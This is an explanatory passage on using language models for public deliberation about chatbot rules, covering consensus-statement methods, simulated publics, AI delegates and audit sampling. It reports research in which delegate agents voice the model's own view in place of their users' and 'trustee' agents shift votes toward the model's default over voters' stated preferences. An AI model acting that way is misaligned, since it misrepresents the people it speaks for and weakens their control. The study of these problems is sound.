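Chooi and colleagues again look for a single statement. They object to the Schulze method because it lets a slight majority override a minority, however strongly the minority objects. Their alternative, the proportional veto core, gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the participants can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. In the Polis example, 12 of the 100 participants belonged to the smaller opinion group and declined to support the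 rule against volunteering views. They could block the rule if they all preferred more than 88% of the alternatives to it.

Software doesn't have to identify the group in advance, which avoids a weakness of the Polis score. The three wheelchair users whom Polis would absorb into a larger group could block a statement if they all preferred more than 97% of the alternatives. But if there were only 20 statements, three people in 100 could not block anything, because there would be too few alternatives. The researchers' approximate version also includes a tolerance, ε, and a group whose share of the population is no larger than ε has no veto.

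How much a group can veto also depends on which alternatives the language model tends to write, because the group has to prefer a large enough share of them. Chooi and colleagues therefore want a distribution of statements broadly acceptable to the voters. Whoever chooses the model and its instructions still has considerable influence.

Their algorithm for finding a statement in the core draws a set of statements, then repeatedly picks a person at random and removes that person's least favourite until one statement is left. The number of statements needed does not depend on the size of the population, but for a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 10,800 statements and almost as many vetoes. If people compared the statements two at a time, as the researchers suggest, this would take about 58 million comparisons. Real voters could not make that many, so anyone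 who wanted the full guarantee would have to use predicted preferences. The proof assumes true preferences, so the guarantee would then apply to the predicted voters and might fail for the real ones.

Much smaller samples may be enough in practice. In simulations with language-model personas, 20 voters and 20 statements were almost always sufficient. The Schulze method did worse than the veto rule on every topic, but the absolute differences were small. On abortion, the statement chosen by the Schulze method needed an average tolerance of about 0.01 to avoid being blocked, compared with 0.001 for the veto rule.

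The researchers also asked a language model to write a common-ground statement on each topic without telling it anything about the voters. On abortion, it did about as well as the Schulze method when the personas were politically mixed. When the personas were all conservative, its statements needed an average tolerance of 0.28, which was worse than picking a statement at random. Because a language model also played the voters, the result cannot show how accurately the model would predict what real conservatives endorse. But it suggests that a model's apparent skill at finding common ground can depend on how closely the public resembles the one it implicitly assumed.

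### Keeping or dropping the final vote

These systems differ in whether anyone has to judge the text at the end.

| System | What people supply | What the model predicts | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | An opinion | Each person's agreement with the drafts | The same people |
| Habermas Machine | An opinion and a critique | Each person's ranking of the drafts | The same people |
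| Fish and colleagues | Survey answers | Each person's rating of any statement | 100 new people, in the trial |
| PROSE | Any text they have written | Each person's rating of any statement | Nobody has to |

Boehmer and colleagues built the program PROSE to put their theory into practice, and tried it on drug reviews and a Polis conversation. The program needs only a collection of texts and a target length, which makes it very useful for summarising opinions that people have already published. It could also turn reviews of a chatbot into a list of "what users want" without the reviewers' knowledge.

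Suppose a reviewer thinks every chatbot has a political leaning and wants companies to make theirs disclose it. If she complains that AI companies push their politics on people, a model might reasonably predict that she would support a rule against chatbots volunteering their views. In the Habermas Machine, she could rank that rule last and explain why in her critique. A system that only predicts her view would count her as a supporter, and its output wouldn't reveal the mistake.

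Keeping the final vote is cheaper than it may seem. Bakker and colleagues paid participants an average of £15 an hour. At that rate, five people who spend 15 minutes on a question cost about £19. A company could put a thousand borderline questions about its chatbot to a thousand different groups for about £19,000 in pay. Five people do not represent a country, so a serious exercise would cost many times more, but a large AI company could still afford it. It could not hold a vote on each of a million conversations a week, because no user will wait 15 minutes for an answer, so forecasts are hardest to avoid when the model applies a rule. The company can check forecasts against real votes much more easily while people are still choosing the rule.

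## Simulating a whole public with language models

Even PROSE needs texts written by real people, but simulating a public doesn't require any. A company could tell a language model to answer as a retired farmer, then a student, then a nurse, until the personas resembled the country's population. It could have them debate whether a chatbot should volunteer political opinions, and then count their votes. This would take minutes, so the company could repeat it for every borderline case that a rule leaves open.

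### Leike's proposal

Jan Leike's *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023) describes a more careful version of this idea. Leike led alignment research at OpenAI at the time but wrote it in a personal capacity. Technology companies were making most decisions about their chatbots' values alone, and he worried that without a better process they would choose whatever made the most money.

Leike saw a role for real mini-publics, which could, for example, write an AI constitution. But they could not judge each of the examples that developers use to train a model on it. He put the cost of a reasonably representative mini-public at hundreds of thousands of dollars. By his estimate, a dollar's worth of a cheap 2023 language model could simulate a deliberation that would take people dozens of hours. His plan has four steps:

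1. Hired reviewers go through chatbot conversations and collect value questions, such as grey areas in the content policy.
2. People from varied backgrounds deliberate on these questions, with AI assistants to help them find facts, and the organisers record the discussions and decisions. Each participant also writes a page or two about what shaped their views, such as their upbringing, politics and firm moral beliefs.
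3. Developers train a language model to imitate each participant, given that person's background.
4. When a new question comes up, copies of the model deliberate on it, each with a different background, and software combines their views into an answer.

Leike wanted written backgrounds for the simulated participants because people of the same age, sex and income often disagree. He left open how to combine their views. The participants could talk until they reached a compromise, hold an ordinary vote, or use quadratic voting, in which people can buy extra votes on issues they care about, each at a higher price than the last. Real voters would be tempted to trade votes under quadratic voting, but this can be forbidden in a simulation. He would rerun the deliberation with different participants to see how fragile the result was.

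Leike imagined a button next to each ChatGPT answer that would let the user contest it by starting a simulated mini-public on whether the answer was appropriate. The user could read the whole discussion and join in. If the simulated public disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers and from there into the model's training, or the user could keep it private and have the discussion deleted. For example, someone whose chatbot gave an unrequested opinion on abortion law could find out within minutes whether a cross-section of simulated citizens objected.

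Leike considered three measures of success. The first was validation loss, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He thought it would reveal little, because it rewards matching people's exact phrases, and he cared about the spirit of their views. The second was to have the participants rate how well the model represented their values and their way of deliberating. The third was to put the same question to a real mini-public and check whether it reached the same decision as the model. He thought the third came closest to measuring what matters, but it was also the most expensive.

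He also wanted real people to keep checking some of the results for as long as the system ran, in case the model made mistakes on unfamiliar questions. Such checks are possible only if the backgrounds belong to real people who could hold the same deliberation.

Leike acknowledged several drawbacks. Most people would never take part, or even have the chance of being selected that a civic lottery gives them. The few whose discussions trained the model would have a large influence on every result. If a decision turned out badly, people could look for the mistake in the discussion, but they could not hold anyone to account, because no person had made the decision. He expected the model to reproduce stereotypes and thought it would be hard to simulate people changing their minds. He presented the system as a cheap approximation of democratic processes and said it should not replace them. In his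 view, people should always be involved in important decisions.

Even with these drawbacks, the proposal compares well with a private decision by executives. Anyone could read the deliberations, write up their own background and see whether including them would have changed the result. But this is of little use if the simulated participants don't behave like the people they represent.

### How personas answer surveys

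A simulated public needs personas that hold the opinions similar people hold and that change their minds because of what others say. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested both requirements in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*.

To check the opinions, the researchers took 640 ready-made Korean personas, each with a short life story, and balanced them by sex, age, education and region. They asked every persona eight questions from two national surveys, on the environment and the low birth rate, and offered two answers to each question. They did this with six language models from four companies.

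With OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, the main model, the personas' answers differed from those of the matching demographic groups by an average of 29 percentage points. The personas also tended to agree with each other almost unanimously. On housing, 98% of them preferred loosening income limits on home loans to reserving more housing for young families, compared with 53% of real respondents. A company that got such a result for a chatbot rule would think the public overwhelmingly supported it, when only about half did.

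The personas were no better at showing which groups disagreed. In 110 comparisons, one demographic group in the real survey favoured a position more than another. The personas matched the direction of the difference in 49, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in the other 10. Many of the real differences were small, so some of these misses may be noise. But in the 39 comparisons where the real groups differed by more than five points, the personas got the direction right 14 times and wrong 19 times. A company could not use such personas to find out whether older people object to opinionated chatbots more than younger people do.

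Personas within a group also disagreed with one another much less than real people do. On the original questionnaires, which offer more options, two GPT-6-sol personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same first and second preferences about 46% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people with the same characteristics.

More detailed personas did not solve the problem. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol was an average of 41 points away from the public across the eight questions. Basic demographic facts reduced the gap to 30 points, and when a life story was added, the gap was 31. The other five models were between 23 and 31 points away, and none got the direction of group differences right in more than half of the comparisons. American personas did no better against Pew Research Center surveys.

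### Changing sides without an audience

The researchers then put the personas into groups of six, with three on each side of a question. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds and could read everything the others had said. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent which side it was on.

The discussions looked like deliberation. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, and most groups that started evenly split ended with a clear majority. Two other language models rated the discussions as respectful and the agents as more responsive to one another with each round.

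In the control condition, each agent gave its three speeches alone and saw only its own earlier ones. The agents were still counted in groups of six, and the results were nearly the same as after a debate. On the housing question, an average of 5.70 agents out of six favoured looser loan limits after a debate, compared with 5.55 after speaking alone. In five of the six models, the average difference between the two conditions was less than half an agent per group.

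Most of the agents' apparent changes of mind did not require anyone else's arguments. Repeating the survey without any speeches changed only 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers and left the groups close to evenly split, which suggests that an agent's own speeches account for much of its change. The other agents had some effect. A group's results differed more between debating and speaking alone than between two rounds of speaking alone, especially on the one question that divided the personas.

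A small change to the instructions had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a line to the first prompt reminding each agent which side it had chosen, the share of GPT-6-sol agents that changed sides fell from 48% to zero. In the other models, it fell to between 1% and 15%. An organiser could therefore make a simulated public look open-minded or stubborn by deleting or adding one sentence.

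Reading the transcripts would not reveal any of this, because groups in which no agent changed sides scored at least as well as the others on giving reasons, showing respect and responding to earlier points. This weakens one attraction of Leike's proposal, that anyone could inspect the deliberation. Readers could spot a bad argument, but they could not tell whether a good discussion had caused the decision.

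### Repeating the Shin-Kori poll

Jang and colleagues also compared simulated groups with a real mini-public, the kind of test Leike considered most relevant. The mini-public was the 2017 deliberative poll in which South Korean citizens recommended finishing two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6.

The researchers built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the poll's first survey, and matched the agents to the panel by initial opinion, sex and age. Each agent received one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents stated their position, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again and then debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage of those taking a side who wanted to resume construction.

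| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, though the majority was narrow with GPT-4.1-mini. The real panel decided the opposite. Opinion in the real panel hardly changed during its discussions, whereas opinion in the simulated groups shifted by up to 18 points. If the South Korean government had consulted all six models as a precaution, their agreement would have made the wrong answer seem more reliable.

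Discussion caused only part of the error. With four of the models, most agents already favoured halting after reading the summaries, and in three of these cases discussion moved opinion slightly or moderately back towards the real result. With the other two models, discussion overturned a majority that had been right. As in the earlier experiment, agents who spoke alone ended up within nine points of those who debated.

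Many members of the real panel also made up their minds during the process, which its steady percentages don't show. The undecided share fell from 35.8% at the first survey to 3.3% by the end. Support for resuming construction therefore rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, and support for halting it rose from about 28% to 39%. These changes happened to leave the balance between the two sides almost the same.

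The agents gave little weight to one another's arguments. The researchers showed them an argument against their current position and varied only its supposed source. Among GPT-6-sol agents, 75% switched sides if the argument had no source, 34% if it came from an expert and 18% if it came from another participant. If the researchers presented it as the agent's own previous statement, 93% switched. A simulation is a poor model of a citizens' assembly if its participants discount an argument because a fellow citizen made it.

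All the models could name the panel's real recommendation when the researchers asked them directly. The researchers gave the plant a fictional name to stop this knowledge from interfering, but no model moved more than two points closer to the panel. Telling each agent its respondent's original answer helped, and five of the six models then ended with the right majority. But this was mostly because the agents adopted whichever side they were given, so the improvement came from the real survey.

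When support in two groups differed by more than five points in the real survey, the agents ranked the groups correctly in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, depending on the model. This is far better than in the first experiment, perhaps because these agents were given their respondent's party and South Korea's parties disagree about nuclear power. Their estimates of each group's support were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

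The comparison has limits. The real panel spent three days with experts, moderators and question-and-answer sessions, while the agents had two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, and each made three short speeches. The researchers knew only five facts about each respondent, and they switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. The comparison also covers only one poll in one country. Most importantly for Leike's proposal, nobody had trained these models on recorded deliberations, which was the purpose of his second and third steps. The results are therefore strong evidence against prompting an ordinary chatbot to act as a public, but weaker evidence against a system built the way he suggested.

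### Better forecasts from real answers

Simulations do better when researchers know more about the people being simulated. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on their life stories and views on society. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Most of the later debate has centred on how well a model could predict those answers.

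The original 2024 version became known for a figure of 85%. As Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, explains it, the simulated people were 85% as consistent with participants' answers as the participants themselves were when they retook the survey. The researchers have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model:

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
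|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

On these figures, the interview-based simulations match people's answers about 87% as well as people match their own when asked again. Always giving the most common answer would reach about 75% without distinguishing between people at all, so the simulations are better judged by how much they improve on that baseline. Using interviews and surveys together closes about two thirds of the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency.

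A language model given a person's demographic facts predicts their answers barely better than guessing the most common answer. Giving it a short paragraph about the person works no better, which raises doubts about Leike's plan to rely on a page or two of background. The interviews averaged about 6,500 words. A page or two might be enough if participants chose well what to include, but that isn't a safe assumption.

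Park and colleagues also measured eight ways in which simulated populations differ from real ones. For example, simulated people vary too little, and their opinions match their ideology too closely. Adding the interviews and survey answers roughly halved seven of these distortions, but it did not stop simulated people from behaving too rationally in games played for money. A consensus score calculated from simulated votes would reflect the remaining distortions. If simulated people within each opinion group vary too little, a statement that most of the group accepts may appear to have nearly unanimous support.

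A second large American project had more mixed results. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares real people with their "digital twins", models meant to answer as those people would, on 164 outcomes in 19 studies. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, reports that the twins captured some of the relative differences between people but had difficulty predicting individuals precisely. More detailed descriptions of the people also made the simulated answers more progressive, so although added detail can remove errors, it can also introduce them.

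Forecasting groups is easier than forecasting individuals if the model starts from a real survey result. Imam trained a language model on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 European countries. The model receives the national result for a question and predicts how a group's result will differ from it. On opinion surveys from familiar series, it correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the clear group differences. Two general-purpose Claude models given the same information got 79–83%, and a simple statistical model without a language model got 77%.

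This looks very different from the coin-toss performance of the Korean personas, but they had to guess the national opinion as well as each group's departure from it. Imam's model does not have to guess the national opinion, which makes its task much easier. On new questions, mostly from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have to change to match a group's real ones. Assuming that every group answers like the whole country gives an error of 5.6%. Imam's company sells a product based on the model and has not disclosed its training sources, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results exactly.

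Imam also used the model to forecast how many affected passengers would change their behaviour during a planned metro closure. Starting from a conventional transport estimate, it forecast 11.8%. Without that estimate, it forecast 45%, almost regardless of the length of the delay. The closure has not happened, so nobody can score either forecast, but the example suggests how much the model depends on the figure it starts from.

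The company deciding about political opinions should therefore survey real people first. It could then use a model to estimate how groups with too few respondents would answer, or how people would react to slightly different wording. This is a useful, cheaper form of polling, but it does not forecast what those people would think after hearing one another.

### The digital twin evaluation framework

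Whether a simulation is good enough depends partly on who chooses the test. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) write in *SIMBENCH* that researchers have mostly evaluated simulations with their own tasks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour propose early quality checks that don't require an expensive survey on the subject. Checking a simulation against real opinions still requires answers from real people, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, has a large collection of them.

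*The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, describes a test based on the organisation's Global Dialogues, in which thousands of people around the world give their views on AI. An evaluator gives a model a demographic profile and some of that group's real answers. For example, the evaluator might tell the model that 70% of young urban American women find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable. The model then predicts what percentage of the group would choose each answer to a new question, such as whether emotional bonds with chatbots are acceptable. The evaluator compares the predictions with the group's real answers.

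The test measures whether predictions are accurate, whether they improve when the model has more information about a group, and whether they are equally good for different populations. Asking for the full spread of answers is sensible because a model that predicts only the majority view would do badly on a divided group. The near-unanimous Korean personas would have failed clearly. Comparing populations also matters because a good average can hide poor predictions for a small group.

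The organisation has piloted the framework but published no scores with its description, and Agnew, its research director, calls the work early-stage. The World Association for Public Opinion Research (WAPOR) scheduled a webinar on the framework for February 2026. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) points out that there is no shared standard for when a simulation is representative enough, and that the framework does not address whether governments should use simulated opinion at all.

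Even an excellent score would cover only half of what Jang and colleagues tested. A model could predict how every group answers a new question and still fail to predict how people in those groups would change their minds in a discussion. To evaluate a simulated mini-public, the organisation would also need to survey people before and after they deliberated, and compare their changes in opinion with the simulated ones. Deliberative polls already produce such survey data, so this would be a natural extension.

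People are also using simulated publics to judge AI policy. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), for example, uses agents based on an international survey of adult skills to simulate how adults with different skills evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. Such a study may suggest which groups a government should talk to, but the agents can't endorse the strategy on Canadians' behalf.

### Simulation as a source of arguments

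Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated discussions to find arguments. Their agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first speech and 4.1 by the end, and about three quarters gave reasons for both sides. Organisers of a citizens' assembly on chatbots could run many of these discussions beforehand and look for considerations missing from their briefing material. For example, they might find the argument that a chatbot can reveal a political leaning through the examples it chooses, even if it never states an opinion.

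This use avoids most of the problems with simulated votes because the assembly's members can judge an argument on its merits, regardless of how many personas made it or whether real farmers would. *Plurals* (2024) takes a similar view of its own software, which lets users build groups of simulated people who deliberate. It describes the system as inspired by human deliberation, not a substitute for it, and claims only the benefits of deliberation that concern the quality of the result.

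However, nobody can yet say how good these lists of arguments are. Jang and colleagues used surveys that record people's opinions but not their reasons, so they could not check whether the agents had missed anything important. The quality of an argument is also hard to measure. GPT-6-sol gave its own debates an average of 2.75 out of 3 for justification, while two other models gave them 1.95. Two human readers who scored a sample of the speeches agreed only slightly with each other.

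A simulated public is most likely to omit arguments that depend on unusual experience. A blind user might object to a chatbot's unrequested political commentary because her screen reader has to read it aloud before the answer. If the personas in each demographic group respond alike, adding more of them may never produce that objection. Organisers who treated the simulated list of arguments as complete could leave her worse off than if they had run no simulation, because they would have less reason to ask her.

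Leike's contest button could work on the same basis. The simulated discussion might show a user or a reviewer an objection that ChatGPT's answer had ignored, and a person could then decide whether the objection was a good one. If the simulated vote only determined which answers a person reviewed, a mistaken vote against a good answer would waste some of the reviewer's time, but one in favour of a bad answer would do more harm because nobody would look at that answer again. Reviewers would therefore need to check some of the approved answers too.

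## AI agents that speak for real people

An AI delegate is an AI agent that interviews a real person and then speaks for that person in a discussion. The blind user whom a simulated public might overlook could send one. It would ask what she thinks about chatbots volunteering political opinions, learn that her screen reader makes her sit through them, and raise this with other people's delegates. Another model would then draft a rule from what the delegates said. She would spend a few minutes on the interview and would not need to attend the discussion, so her delegate could take part in far more decisions than she has time for. But she would have to trust it to argue as she would, or check what it said.

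### From augmented democracy to Habermolt

César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, presented an early version of this idea in a TED talk. His website *Augmented Democracy* defines it as using digital twins to help people participate directly in many democratic decisions. In CCCB Lab's *Augmented Democracy*, he imagines the public voting on every law before parliament, so that anyone could compare politicians with their voters. Because holding so many votes would be extremely expensive, each citizen would train an avatar to vote instead.

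Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, explored using people's preferences on policy proposals to build AI agents that represent those people. A later chapter, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), describes tests in which six language models tended to predict people's choices more accurately than a rule that infers everyone's views from their political orientation. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample also gave a better estimate of the whole population's preferences than the sample alone. However, these agents only predict choices and don't argue for them, which a delegate also has to do.

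Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe a public website on which agents take part in whole deliberations:

1. The agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views.
2. At intervals the user has chosen, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those on which it judges that it knows enough.
3. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf and may propose a statement for the group.
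4. It ranks all the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner from the agents' rankings.
5. The user can inspect and change anything the agent has done. A weekly email points to the action that a language model considers most likely to misrepresent the user.

The Habermas Machine leaves the final ranking to people, whereas a Habermolt user may not even know that a deliberation took place.

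The site had collected 2,404 opinions when Low and colleagues analysed it, and many of them were very similar. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in meaning, opinions in the same deliberation had an average similarity of 0.745 when agents wrote them from memory and 0.649 when agents had first interviewed their users about the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that agents often give the language model's view of a topic instead of the user's. A company that counted such opinions as its users' views would overestimate how much its users agree.

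Users could have corrected this, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, and some may never have looked. Correcting an agent's memory doesn't change its earlier opinions, so users have more to fix by hand as their agents do more. Low and colleagues warn that misrepresentation could distort decisions while creating "the appearance of broad participation".

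They also compared ten ways of producing the group's final statement. Two language models judged which statements each agent would recognise as its own, and how easily a policymaker could act on them. Nobody asked the users, so the recognition scores are only predicted endorsements. Habermolt's method did best on recognition, but the two models gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being actionable. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Critics have complained that the top statements on Polis are similarly vague.

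### Drafting rules and dividing a budget

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of AI delegates, first with simulated people and then with real ones. The team, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, began with 1,000 discussions about rules for AI swarms, which are groups of agents that work together with little human direction. Each discussion had five delegates, each representing a different persona. After every round, another model, called the Policy Writer, drafted or revised a list of three to ten rules. It could end a discussion after any round from the fifth to the twentieth, once it judged that another round would change nothing, and it ended all 1,000 after the fifth.

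The personas were easy to satisfy. In 90% of cases, they found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy, and they rated that policy 4.65 out of 5 for how well it represented them. But they also found that rule in 69% of the policies they saw from other groups, where they had no delegate, and rated those policies 3.97. The policies had a lot in common, and 916 of them required human approval for some kinds of action. Each policy had room for ten rules and each group had only five delegates, so there was little need to drop anyone's favourite. A few policies contained less obvious ideas, such as protecting an agent from punishment if it reports a problem, much as the law protects human whistleblowers.

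To create real disagreement, the researchers had the delegates divide a budget between four priorities. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for using personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and giving people ownership of their data. More money for one meant less for another. The researchers measured each persona's influence by comparing the budget it wanted with the group's final budget:

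similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |persona's percentage − group's percentage|

Suppose a persona wants to give 40% to consent and 20% to each of the other three, and the group gives 30% to consent, 30% to surveillance limits and 20% to each of the other two. The differences add up to 20, so the similarity is 90.

Across 5,947 of these deliberations, the researchers randomly varied the instructions that personas gave their delegates. A persona gained influence by telling its delegate to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to argue for specific percentages. Speaking later in a round also helped, and delegates running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the four rival models. It made no significant difference whether a delegate argued in logical steps or made simple emotional appeals. Jang and colleagues' simulated citizens also gave little weight to one another's arguments.

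These effects are a few points at most, but having a delegate also adds only a few points. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini models, the final budgets had an average similarity to the persona's own budget of 75.0 in groups where the persona had a delegate and 68.8 in groups where it didn't, a difference of about 6.2 points. Every ten extra words per message added 0.36 points. If that holds across the range the researchers tested, a delegate that writes 100 words per message gains about 3.4 points over one that writes five, which is more than half the benefit of having a delegate. Going from the most to the least cooperative setting adds about 3.1 points.

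Talkative and stubborn people also dominate human meetings, and Anthis and colleagues gave each delegate one message per round partly to prevent this. But a delegate's user can gain the same advantage with one line of instructions and keep it in every deliberation the delegate joins. Users who don't know this would lose influence without noticing. The researchers suggest giving each delegate a speaking budget, which nobody has tested in this setting.

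### Comparing delegates with taking part

In the preregistered study with real people, 746 US adults passed an attention check. They each went through three processes in random order, with a different AI topic each time:

- In direct discussion, the participant joined a group chat with four AI agents playing other people, while the Policy Writer drafted the budget.
- With a delegate, the participant answered three questions in an interview, and the delegate then took their place in a discussion among agents.
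- With a single AI, the Policy Writer interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews with personas and wrote the budget alone.

"Direct discussion" therefore meant one human among AI agents. The researchers never tested a group of humans, so the study cannot show how delegates compare with a citizens' assembly or an ordinary meeting. Participants split evenly when asked to compare delegates with a discussion among humans, but they had to imagine that discussion.

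Average satisfaction at the end, on a ten-point scale, was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for delegates and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues emphasise that delegates closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in procedural justice, their term for how fair people considered the process. The table shows the advantages over the single AI in standard deviations. The percentages for the final rating and the ratings during the process were calculated from these rounded figures.

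| Measure | Delegates' advantage | Direct discussion's advantage | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final satisfaction rating | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Procedural justice questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Delegates did better than the single AI on every measure, which is good evidence that people prefer a representative to one model that weighs up everything. But 68% is the most favourable of the three satisfaction figures. When participants compared all three processes after trying them, delegates closed only slightly more than half of the gap.

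Bad representation does not seem to explain the rest of the gap between delegates and direct discussion. Participants generally thought their delegates had represented them accurately, and adjusting for this barely changed the gap. Nothing else the researchers measured explained it either, so people may value taking part themselves.

Watching a delegate may also change people's minds. Participants' preferred budgets shifted by an average of 13.9 percentage points after a delegate represented them, compared with 15.4 after direct discussion. However, every participant went through some process between the two surveys, so the study did not measure how much their answers would have shifted if the researchers had simply asked twice.

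Participants whose delegates were less cooperative liked delegation more, compared with direct discussion. This would give a company that wanted satisfied users a reason to make its delegates pushier, even though pushiness gave some personas extra influence in the simulations.

### Fairness as a questionnaire score

The researchers adapted their fairness questionnaire from Colquitt's 2001 work on justice in organisations. After each process, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much influence they had over the outcome and how far the process was consistent, unbiased, ethical and based on accurate information. Fairness scores for delegates and direct discussion did not differ significantly. The 95% confidence interval for direct discussion's advantage ran from −0.01 to 0.12 standard deviations, so any difference is probably small.

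This amounts to judging a procedure by its approval rate. None of the five questions covers whether participants could express their views, reply to an objection or appeal against the result. Two of them are hard for a participant to answer, because someone who has gone through a process once cannot know whether it treats everyone consistently, and may not know whether the agents' information was accurate. A company could still cite the result as evidence that a process is just as fair when delegates replace people.

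Some written comments contain complaints that the average score does not reflect. One participant reported having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another felt that the other agents had steamrolled their delegate. Others praised their delegates for reflecting their priorities or avoiding harsh debate. Anthis and colleagues do not report how common each kind of comment was, so the complaints cannot show that delegation is generally unfair. But only the question about influence comes close to addressing the complaint about agency, and the overall score combines it with four others. The score measures perceived legitimacy, as do the ratings of the moral graph.

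The researchers cautiously conclude that delegates should amplify what people contribute, not replace their participation. Their case for delegates is strongest for decisions that most people could not take part in anyway, because the subject requires long training or a company cannot share the relevant information. Without delegates, executives might make these decisions privately. But if the discussion is confidential, a user cannot check what her delegate said.

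### Mirroring a person or judging for them

A delegate will sometimes hear an argument that its user has not. Suppose a user wants chatbots to volunteer their political views because she prefers an open bias to a hidden one. Another delegate then presents evidence that such comments sway people who don't notice them. Her delegate could keep defending her stated view, or argue for what it thinks she would want if she knew this. Anthis and colleagues let a delegate change the position it argued for if the discussion disproved its user's reasons, but did not let it claim that the user had changed her mind or accept a proposal on her behalf.

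Political theorists have long debated the same choice for human representatives. They use "delegate" more narrowly, for a representative who does what the voters would do, and call one who follows his or her own judgment a "trustee". Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, telling the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrifices his judgment to their opinion betrays them.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using four language models and 100 synthetic American voters. To mirror a voter, a model predicted whether that voter would support a policy. To act as a trustee, it estimated how well off the voter would be after voting yes and after voting no. In one version, it gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for each of the next six five-year periods, and the software added them up:

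U(α) = Σ<sub>t=0…5</sub> α<sup>t</sup> u<sub>t</sub>

Here *u*<sub>t</sub> is the score for period *t*, and α sets how much the future counts. The trustee votes for the option with the higher total. Suppose the vote is on a rule that lets chatbots volunteer political views. Over six periods, a model scores adopting the rule at 80, 60, 50, 40, 40 and 40, and rejecting it at 50, 55, 60, 60, 60 and 60. If α is 1, the totals are 310 and 345, and the trustee votes against the rule. If α is 0.5, the totals are about 131 and 106, and the trustee votes for it, so whoever sets α can reverse the user's vote without any new information about her.

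On questions where experts largely agree, trustees that gave weight to the long term usually moved closer to the experts. Average support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On contested questions, the trustees moved towards the model's default, which is the answer it gives when it has no voter to represent. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The change was largest for Republican voters, whose votes on contested questions matched the default 19% of the time under mirroring and 62% under a trustee. For Democrats, the figure fell from 92% to 86%.

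Every model's default already agreed with the experts on the expert questions, so the improvement there may come from a model substituting its own opinion rather than from better judgment about a voter's interests. The experiment cannot distinguish the two. The voters were also synthetic, so nobody could say whether a trustee had served them well. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge both limitations, and they want companies to tell users if an agent departs from their stated preferences.

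Mirroring also preserves mistakes that people would correct if they heard the evidence. A delegate could avoid some of this by taking an important new argument back to its user and asking what she thinks. That would take a little of her time and leave the judgment to her. In Habermolt, most users did not correct their agents when they had to do it on their own initiative, which suggests that the delegate should ask her directly.

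## Auditing a sample of AI decisions

A delegate that consults its user about every important argument takes up her time, and no company can consult the public about a million conversations a week. With audit sampling, people judge a sample of the model's decisions afterwards. The chatbot answers everyone, auditors draw some of its answers at random, and reviewers decide whether each was acceptable. The auditors then report a pass rate, the share of sampled answers the reviewers accepted. They could use this method to check whether the chatbot follows a rule against volunteering political views.

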